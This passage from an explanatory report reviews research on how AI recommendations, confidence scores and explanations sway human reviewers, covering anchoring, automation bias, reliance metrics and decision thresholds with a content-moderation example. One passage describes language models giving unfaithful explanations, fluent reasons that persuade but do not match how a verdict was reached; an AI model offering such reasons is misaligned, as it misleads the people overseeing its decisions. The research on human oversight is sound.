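# How AI recommendations and explanations influence human reviewers' decisions

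## The reviewer's task and how influence on it is measured

AI systems now give answers to many questions that a person must still decide, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a defendant is likely to be rearrested, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. The person considers the system's answer together with the case and makes the final decision. This is partly for legal reasons, since the EU's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) also note in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert can answer for a decision in a way that an algorithm cannot.

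In this report, the reviewer is the person with the authority to decide, and the verdict is the system's stated answer, such as "remove" or "allow". Reviewers who see a verdict sometimes decide differently than they would have alone, and the verdict is shown to them for that purpose. A change of mind can be an improvement, a mistake or simple deference, and these look alike to an observer.

The example used throughout is a witness to an attack who posts a graphic image of it. The platform's written rule against graphic violence requires removing the image. But a model trained on past moderation decisions classifies it as a post to keep, because it resembles others that earlier reviewers kept. The rule is a cited rule when the system quotes it as applying to the case. The model's assessment is a learned judgment because it comes from patterns in training examples rather than from a written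 rule. Neither is obviously mistaken, though whoever wrote the rule may not have considered witnesses, and the earlier reviewers may have been careless.

A screen that passes this case to a reviewer could contain any mixture of the following:

- the facts of the case: the image, its caption, the account that posted it
- a verdict, here "leave up"
- a confidence score, such as 84%
- reasons for the verdict, for instance that the poster seems to be documenting an event
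- evidence that the reviewer can check, such as a news report of the attack
- the text of the rule

An AI's explanations and the underlying evidence are separate forms of assistance, and people use them differently. In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. A study that compares "AI assistance" with "no assistance" treats these different forms of assistance as one.

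### The judge-advisor experiment

If the reviewer sees the verdict "leave up" and leaves the image up, she may have followed the AI or she may have already thought so, and agreement alone doesn't show which. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) applied a set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases. Their influence index, which is the agreement after the advice minus the agreement before it, was at most 0.27, for X-rays, which means that much of the agreement existed before the clinicians saw the advice.

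Asking reviewers how far they relied on the system does not solve this either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, so a person can distrust a system and still rely on it because she has nothing better to go on.

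The standard solution comes from older research on advice between people. In a judge-advisor experiment, the "judge" decides alone, receives advice from the "advisor", and then makes a final decision, free to keep or change the first answer. In the AI version, the reviewer sees the image, records "remove", learns that the AI's verdict is "leave up", and records a final decision. This gives the experimenter three answers per case instead of one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence.

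Writing down an answer first may make people less willing to change it, so this design can understate the influence of a verdict that appears together with the case. The alternative is to randomly assign people to screens with or without a verdict and compare the groups. This keeps the working conditions realistic but measures only an average effect, because nobody knows what a reviewer would have decided alone in any single case.

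### What counts as relying too much

Four terms recur in this literature, and researchers do not always keep them apart.

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a reviewer sees influences her later judgment more than its value as information justifies. If the AI is usually right, moving towards its verdict is sensible, and only the excess movement is anchoring. Reviewers can also anchor on their own answers. A reviewer who has committed to "remove" can stick to it only because she said it first, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring.

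Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. It requires the source to be a machine, whereas anchoring does not, so a colleague's verdict could anchor the reviewer just as well. An experimenter can separate the two effects by keeping the advice the same and changing only whether it is labelled as coming from a machine or a person.

Overreliance means accepting the AI's verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, not causes, so reviewers who are tired, anchored or badly informed can all produce the same number of these errors. Both also apply only when there is a right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that there may not be one when the advice is moral.

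Even with a known right answer, there are two common ways of keeping score. Some researchers look only at the final decision and the AI's verdict. Others, following Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the cases where the reviewer's first judgment and the AI's verdict differed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies took each approach. With two possible answers there are eight patterns:

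| First judgment | AI's verdict | Final decision | Scored on the final decision | Scored only on first disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | wrongly kept own answer |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | rightly switched |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | wrongly switched |
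| right | wrong | right | appropriate | rightly kept own answer |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The choice of method matters most in the top row. A reviewer whose wrong first judgment the AI confirmed counts as overrelying under one method and is excluded under the other. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they don't show whether the reviewer relied on the AI or on her own judgment. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone to abandon a correct answer and one that fails to correct a wrong answer. Excluding these cases seems right for measuring influence, but the AI's confirmation may still do harm by stopping the reviewer from reconsidering a wrong first judgment.

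### Measuring the change of mind

For judgments on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer first rates the case for removing an image at 80 out of 100. The AI rates it at 20, and she settles on 65. The weight is (65 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's rating. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative number means she moved away from it. The best weight depends on how accurate the reviewer and the AI are and on whether their errors are related. If they were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, it would be best to average their ratings, which is a weight of 0.5, so she would have moved too little. If the AI guessed at random, even 0.25 would be too much.

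The measure is of little use for a choice between "remove" and "leave up" because, as Campagner and colleagues point out, it is informative only for numerical judgments. In a two-way choice, a reviewer who initially disagrees with the AI scores 1 if they switch and 0 if they don't. For a reviewer who agrees from the start, the denominator is zero, so the measure is undefined. It also doesn't show whether a change improved the decision.

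Schemmer and colleagues therefore use two proportions, one for each way of getting a disagreement right:

relative AI reliance = times a wrong reviewer switched to a right AI / times the reviewer was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = times a right reviewer resisted a wrong AI / times the reviewer was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the AI in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 62 of them. She switches to the AI's answer in 34 of those 62, so her relative AI reliance is 0.55. She was right in the other 38 and keeps her answer in 32 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 0.84. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both. A reviewer who always switched would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who never switched would score the reverse, so either score alone can easily be raised by making reviewers more or less willing to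 defer in general.

Recent data from real tasks show a pattern similar to this invented reviewer's. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets covering over 41,000 human decisions on skin lesions, colonoscopies, fake videos, rearrest and other matters. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the person was right in 13%. Per hundred cases, people therefore passed up about 14 corrections and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in fewer than three, so they made more errors by keeping their own answers than by deferring to the AI. I would not apply this finding to reviewers who see the AI's verdict as soon as they open a case, because the measure requires people to have an answer of their own.

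The two proportions can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that point to features of the case with explanations that include examples. Examples raised relative AI reliance by an estimated 0.3% to 32.9% compared with features alone, and lowered relative self-reliance by an estimated 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are very wide, but the pattern is consistent with examples making people more willing to agree with the AI in general.

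When an AI is usually right, following it more often improves a reviewer's overall score, even if the reviewer has become no better at spotting its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These gains look less like better judgment when the results are split by whether the advice was correct. People who should have overridden wrong advice did so in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a reliable difference. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice.

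### Bad luck, too little reliance, or the wrong occasions

A more basic objection to all these counts is that they judge reliance by how the case turned out. Suppose a reviewer knows that verdicts of a certain kind are right nine times in ten and accepts one on that basis, but it turns out to be wrong. This counts as overreliance, even though her decision seems reasonable. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition fails to separate two problems, having a false idea of how good the AI is and failing to tell which of its verdicts to accept. They also point to a contradiction that results. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little, yet researchers who apply the usual definition to the same data find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong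 advice.

Their remedy starts from a neutral quantity called the reliance level, which is the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The earlier reviewer with 100 disagreements followed the AI in 40 of them (34 rightly, 6 wrongly) and was right in 66 overall. Always following the AI would have made her right in 62. Suppose the ideal decision-maker could be right in 80 by following the AI 70 times, and in 72 if limited to following it 40 times. The most anyone could gain over always following the AI is then 18 cases, and she gained 4. She lost 8 (80 − 72) by following the AI too seldom and 6 (72 − 66) by following it in the wrong cases.

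Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss, each expressed as a share of the 18. Separating them is useful because they call for different remedies. A reviewer who underestimates the AI may only need to see its track record, but one who cannot tell its good verdicts from its bad ones needs better information, or a reason to think harder about the information she has. The drawback is that a researcher has to work out what the ideal decision-maker would have achieved, which requires known answers and a lot of data.

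### Same accuracy, different standard of evidence

Everything so far concerns whether reviewers decide correctly. A display can also change how much evidence they require, which may barely affect their accuracy. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides measures of this change.

"Remove" counts as the yes answer. Each post gives the reviewer an impression of how strong the case for removal is. Posts that should be removed tend to give stronger impressions than posts that should stay, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d') is how well she tells them apart. For the basic model, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the centres of the two groups, in standard deviations. The decision threshold (c) is how strong the impression must be before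 she says yes.

Two observable rates are enough to calculate both. The hit rate H is the share of posts that ought to go and that she removes. The false-alarm rate F is the share of posts that ought to stay and that she removes anyway. Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Z(0.50) is 0 and Z(0.80) is 0.84. Then:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

A reviewer working alone has H = 0.80 and F = 0.20. Her d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and her c is 0, so she favors neither answer. When she can see an AI's verdicts, her H rises to 0.88 and her F to 0.30. Her d' is now 1.70 and her c is −0.33, so she tells the two kinds of post apart about as well as before but says yes on weaker evidence.

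If half of 1,000 posts ought to be removed, her accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, so a manager who tracks accuracy would not notice the shift. Yet wrongful removals have risen from 100 to 150, harming people like the witness, while posts wrongly left up have fallen from 100 to 60. If only 100 of the 1,000 posts ought to be removed, the same error rates produce 270 wrongful removals instead of 180, and accuracy drops to about 72%. Accuracy therefore hides the shift only when the two kinds of post are roughly balanced, as they often are in experiments but may not be in a real queue.

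Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found such a shift with 290 participants, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between groups with and without AI help, but the threshold did. It was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who worked alone. The word "bias" in the title needs qualifying, because the baseline threshold in their model was 1.16, which is very cautious, and the recommendations moved people towards the middle of the scale but not past it. Whether that shift is harmful depends on how bad a false yes is compared with a false no.

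Reviewers may even be right to move their threshold in response to the AI. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best a person can do with an imperfect yes-or-no system is to use two thresholds, one for each output. In the example, a reviewer should require less evidence before removing a post when a reasonably accurate AI recommends removal, and more when it recommends leaving the post up. Moving the threshold is a mistake when the shift is larger than the AI's accuracy justifies. To detect this, a researcher has to know how often the AI is right and calculate c separately for each recommendation, because the two shifts could cancel out in a pooled figure.

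## How seeing the AI's verdict shifts the decision

Suppose the reviewer sees the AI's verdict, "leave up", before she examines the witness's post. She may take it as her provisional answer and look for a reason to change it. She may read the caption closely because it fits the verdict and pass quickly over the injuries. Or she may examine everything as usual but need less convincing before she agrees. All three lead to the same decision, which is all that most experiments record, so researchers infer what happened from other signs, such as where people look, how long they take, and whether their extra errors are wrong removals or posts wrongly left up.

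### The verdict as a starting point

*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes the classic anchoring experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974). They spun a wheel of numbers, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. When people then estimated the share themselves, those who had seen 10 said 25%, and those who had seen 65 said 45%. The wheel's number had no connection to the United Nations, so its whole effect on the estimates was an error. An AI's verdict usually does contain relevant information, so its influence on a reviewer is much harder to judge.

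In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested the pull of an AI's verdict on 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested grade for each. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

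| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The drop doesn't measure the bias alone, because neither column is an unaided reading, so the gap includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than in systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. As Sánchez concludes, the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how much harm this does in routine screening.

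In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), which Sánchez also describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A drop in accuracy after wrong AI advice therefore doesn't show that people were misled because the advice came from an AI.

A more recent study with a real AI and an unaided baseline found a milder effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with the AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, a countdown gave them only ten seconds. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

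The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so for that test it matters most whether a sample reaches 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a right answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%. That figure understates how readily experts yielded to a wrong AI, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right.

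But the AI may not have caused all 38. Visual estimates like these vary a good deal, and an expert who judged the same image again without help would sometimes give an estimate on the other side of 25%. The study did not include a repeat like this.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate (0.55) and the AI's estimate (0.44). The AI's weight was 0.41 without a countdown and 0.48 with one, which they take as a sign that time pressure strengthens anchoring. But the AI's estimate would get some weight in this model even if the experts had never seen it, because a good AI and a careful second look both approach the true percentage. Hurried first estimates are also less accurate and so predict the second ones less well, which would by itself shift weight to the AI. People plausibly lean on an AI more when they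 are short of time, but this design can't establish by how much.

More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, as in the mammogram study. This protects them from its errors but also makes them slower to accept its corrections, a drawback Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge.

Unlike these systems, which gave a grade or a number, a language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, with reasons that may also persuade. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of such a model's errors in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians got the model's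 original recommendations. For the other half, the experimenters inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Blinded assessors gave physicians who received the unaltered advice an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those who received the altered advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but the altered advice had inserted errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the second group's reasoning scores were about 28 points lower on the other three. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

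Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it shows that the course did not prevent the effect, but not whether the course reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so, as with the mammograms, some of the 14-point difference may come from the loss of good advice, which the first group had for all six cases.

### Where the reviewer looks

In anchoring, a reviewer has the relevant facts but weighs them badly. An AI's verdict may also keep her from finding those facts. The best recent evidence on this again comes from breast screening, in cases where the AI gave no warning.

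Taib and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations, once with an AI's prompts and once without. A prompt marks a suspicious area, so an image with no prompt implies that the AI found nothing suspicious. Sánchez reports that, among the cancers the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect.

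This fits the idea that readers search less thoroughly where an AI has found nothing. Because the same readers also worked unaided, a lack of good advice doesn't fully explain the fall, as it might in the mammogram study with invented suggestions. Still, the study had only ten readers, and the experimenters deliberately included many cases on which the AI failed. The result matters for moderation because most systems pass on only some posts and give no warning about the rest. A reviewer who checks a sample of the rest might also search less thoroughly and miss a violation.

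Decision times are weaker evidence that reviewers cut their search short. In the experiment by Benk and Miller, people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, less than any other group. People who could explore evidence but saw no recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Some of that difference is the time it takes to use the exploration tool. A faster decision can also be sensible if the reviewer has good reason to expect that more searching would not change her mind.

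### A lower threshold for agreeing

A reviewer who starts from the facts and searches them fully can still require less evidence when the AI agrees with her. This effect would be clearest if the AI's verdict carried no information, because the verdict could not help her tell one kind of case from the other and could only make her more willing to say yes or no.

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments with 977 participants from three populations: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals. Participants read the abstracts of scientific articles and decided which to include in a literature review. The experimenters assigned each participant to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Those in the recommendation group saw a favourable verdict on relevant and irrelevant abstracts alike, so the verdict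 could not help them tell the two apart. It still influenced their decisions, consistently across the three populations.

The experimenters also varied whether an abstract carried the name of a prestigious journal, a lesser one, or none. This had little effect, except that people included more irrelevant abstracts when these carried a prestigious name. Academics often judge a paper by its journal's reputation, but the AI's opinion influenced participants much more consistently, so they were not simply following any sign of authority.

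Benk and Miller measured the threshold itself, in the experiment described earlier in which people looked for a theme in a set of words. Participants, who were members of the British public, took ten of these puzzles with feedback and then ten without, and the puzzles included misleading words that suggested a false theme. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, an older language model, and the experimenters arranged them to be right 70% of the time. Participants worked under one of five conditions, four of which the experimenters compared with working alone:

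| What participants saw | Threshold compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| No AI | (baseline) |
| A recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| A recommendation, an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| A recommendation and a tool for exploring other interpretations | 0.21 lower |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, no recommendation | 0.09 lower, not statistically significant |

The threshold fell in every condition with a recommendation, including the one where people could explore alternatives to it. It fell most when the recommendation came with an explanation.

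If participants had a sensitivity of 1, an invented but reasonable figure, someone working alone at the baseline threshold of 1.16 would find about 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report about 5% of those that were absent. Lowering the threshold by 0.19 would raise these figures to 32% and 7%, and lowering it by 0.34 would raise them to 37% and 9%. With equal numbers of present and absent themes, overall accuracy would rise slightly, because people who worked alone were so cautious.

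The shift in the average threshold is a little surprising. The AI marked the theme as present in some cases and absent in others, and equal shifts in both directions would have left the average roughly unchanged. Perhaps people who already leaned strongly towards "absent" had little room to move when the AI's verdict was also "absent", and much more when it was "present". If so, the same AI could lower the threshold of an overcautious team and raise that of a team too quick to say "present". Benk and Miller's pooled figures can't be used to test this.

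The evidence that a display without a recommendation has a different effect is weaker than the table suggests. Its shift of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 0.21 to a small rise. That range includes the shift of 0.19 for a bare recommendation. Another result does support a difference, though. Between the ten puzzles with feedback and the ten without, thresholds fell significantly among people who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, but did not fall among people who worked alone or explored the evidence without a recommendation. Sensitivity rose in all conditions, and most among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

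Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise does not protect people from a recommendation's influence. By "experts" they mean members of the public with more task knowledge, not professionals. Participants who knew more were better at distinguishing true themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold in general. This does not quite show that knowledge gives no protection, because it does not compare how far a recommendation moved people with more and less knowledge.

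This is one reason the result need not contradict the studies of doctors, in which experience did reduce the AI's influence. The radiologists and pathologists in those studies differed in how many years they had practised the judgment being tested. The studies also counted errors or measured movement towards the AI's answer, rather than measuring a threshold. Experience seems to reduce the effect of a wrong verdict in some medical tasks, but not to remove it.

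### When following advice is reasonable

In all these experiments people moved towards the AI's verdict, and the researchers called at least part of this shift a bias. Collins objects to that word and criticises a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers used a statistical model to help them predict whether a student would pass or fail a class. The experimenters told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples on which this was true, but its real accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. They then reversed eight of the 36 predictions in the test, which lowered the accuracy to 58%.

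Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student, and those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time helps people move away from an anchor. Collins replies that workers ought to have followed the model, because they had heard it was 85% accurate and had then watched it perform that well. The experimenters had deceived them, and acting on false information is not bias. He also notes that rejecting a prediction is consistent with either adjusting away from an anchor or deferring by default until something looks clearly wrong.

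In the second experiment, the model lacked three facts that the workers could see, such as how much a student studied. Workers who saw the model's predictions did better than those who didn't when the model was right, but worse when it was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues counted the worse results as harm from anchoring. Collins observes that the conditions that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

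He thinks people usually have the opposite problem and depart from good advice too often. He cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues the same year, which Sánchez describes, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis also supports him, because when people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only about a third of the time.

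Collins seems right about Rastogi's experiments, and his defence also applies to some of the medical results. A physician who had read about Goh's trial would have had good reason to trust ChatGPT and no reason to expect planted errors in half of the cases. Going further requires knowing when a sensible reviewer would follow the AI, which can be calculated.

Suppose the reviewer is right about 70% of posts and the AI about 80%, that there are only two possible answers, and that their errors are independent, so that neither is more likely to be wrong where the other is. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

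AI right, reviewer wrong: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24

reviewer right, AI wrong: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 38 of every 100 posts, and the AI is right on about 24 of these, or 63%. If the reviewer knows nothing else, her best fixed policy is to follow the AI every time. She would then be correct on about 80 posts instead of 70, but she would give up a correct answer on 14, which is overreliance as the previous section defines it.

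The cases that reach a reviewer are often not typical, however. A platform may let the AI settle the posts it is confident about and pass on the others. Out of 1,000 posts, an AI with 80% accuracy might settle 750 and be right about 650 of them. It would then be right about only 150 of the 250 that it passed on, which is 60%. If the reviewer is still right about 70% of these, the sums change:

AI right, reviewer wrong: 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

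reviewer right, AI wrong: 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28

Now the AI is right in 18 of 46 disagreements, or 39%. She is right about 60 posts in 100 if she always defers to the AI, and 70 if she never does. The 80% figure she may have seen in training is true of the AI but misleading about her queue. By Collins's defence, she would not be biased, since she acts sensibly on what she believes, but she would still make the wrong decisions about the posts. Her employer could correct this by telling her how often the AI is right about the posts it passes to her.

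Hard posts may be hard for her too. If her accuracy on them is 55%, the AI is right in 55% of disagreements, even though its accuracy has not changed. Under these assumptions, whichever of the two is more accurate on the posts in question is right in most disagreements, so an organisation has to measure the accuracy of both on the same posts.

The weakest assumption is that the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent. A model that learned from past moderation decisions has probably learned some of the moderators' mistakes. Suppose the reviewer is still right about 70% of posts and the AI about 80%, but both are wrong on 12 posts in a hundred instead of 6. They then disagree on 26 posts, and the AI is right on 18 of them, or 69%. Shared errors therefore make the more accurate party a better guide when the two disagree. They also make agreement less reliable, since the answers on which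 the two agree are correct 84% of the time, compared with 90% when errors are independent.

A reviewer also knows more than her average accuracy, because she is surer about some posts than others. Suppose she is 90% sure that the witness's image must be removed, and she is right 90% of the time when she is that sure. Her odds of being right are 9 to 1. If an AI that is right 80% of the time recommends leaving the image up, her odds fall by a factor of 4 to 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. She should still remove the image, though with less confidence. If she had been only 70% sure, her chance of being right would have fallen to 37%, and she should have switched. In general, she should keep her answer when her confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy on posts of that kind.

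This requires her to know how reliable the AI is on the case at hand, and people can apparently use such information when they have it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The experimenters derived the case ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, though the interval around that estimate is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The case ratings were in effect a second opinion, so the trial doesn't show that physicians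 became better at spotting errors unaided.

There is also evidence that people sometimes follow an AI when its advice contradicts a rule they have learned. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave 169 psychology students an easy task: diagnosing an invented disease from images of dark and light cells, according to which colour was more common. The students learned this rule at the start and had to pass a practice round. Half of them then worked with labels, "positive" or "negative", from a supposed AI. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

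Students without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of those ten images, and students with it misclassified 2.21. The unaided students therefore classified 93% of the ten correctly, whereas the AI classified 83% of all images correctly but got all ten of these wrong. Students with the AI still classified most of the ten correctly, so it did not overwhelm their judgment. But they made roughly three times as many errors as the unaided students, even though everything they needed was on the screen.

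In a second experiment, with 199 participants, one group classified 60 images with the AI's labels and then another 25 without them. They kept making the AI's errors without the labels. Since there was no longer a verdict to anchor them or lower their threshold, they had presumably learned from the AI to count such images as positive, despite the written criterion. A moderator who has worked for months with a model that leaves graphic posts up could learn to make the same exceptions, and her colleagues might then mistake her unaided decisions for an independent check on the model.

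## Why reasons and confidence scores can raise acceptance of wrong verdicts

Suppose the screen for the witness's post shows the verdict "leave up" with a confidence score of 84% and a reason: the caption condemns the attack, and the poster seems to be documenting an event. Designers add scores and reasons hoping that wrong verdicts will come with low scores or weak reasons, so that reviewers can tell which verdicts to reject. But in several experiments, reasons made people more willing to accept the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. In others, reasons helped people catch the AI's errors. The results differ partly because some reasons are much easier than others to check against the case.

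### Help when the AI is right, harm when it is wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addressed a weakness in earlier research. Many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. People with the AI's help could have scored higher just by following its recommendations more often.

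Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases where the AI was about as accurate as a person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

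People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations added no significant gain over the confidence score. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Benk and Miller's later result fits this pattern, since the decision threshold in their experiment fell furthest when an explanation came with the recommendation.

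### What makes a reason persuasive

People who can give reasons for an answer usually know something about the subject, so a reviewer may take the mere presence of a reason as a sign of competence. This inference is less reliable for a language model, which can write a plausible reason for almost any verdict. The reason may also read well and persuade without matching how the system reached the verdict, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an unfaithful explanation. The classifier might have favoured the witness's post because the account is old and has no previous violations, while the reason on the screen is about the caption.

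Most explanations also give only the reasons for the verdict. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues asked 150 online workers to judge 50 beer reviews. One group saw highlights only on words that supported the AI's answer, and another also saw highlights on words that pointed the other way. The two-sided highlights increased reliance on wrong answers less than the one-sided ones did. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that opened with praise but ended with criticism. A reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped reading before the criticism. However, the group with one-sided highlights was more accurate overall. The same trade-off could affect a dissenting explanation, which argues for the opposite verdict.

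A third possibility is that fluent text makes readers feel they have understood the case. If so, explanations should make people more confident but not more accurate, and one small experiment found this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a text explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer after each step.

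| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which brought no further gain in accuracy. However, no group took a third look without an explanation, so extra time alone may have raised confidence. The students had already had one chance to revise their answers, which could have made them reluctant to do so again. With so few people, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect of the explanation on accuracy.

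The explanations also did not lower students' accuracy in cases where they had first disagreed with an AI that was wrong. It was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. Any harm would come later, because a reviewer who is surer of a wrong decision may be less inclined to consult a colleague or to reconsider when the witness appeals.

### Laypeople and physicians judging skin lesions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of written explanations, compared them with other kinds of AI assistance. Its 623 lay participants tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The main figures in the 2025 preprint match those in a trade report on the published version, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical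 decision-making?* (2026).

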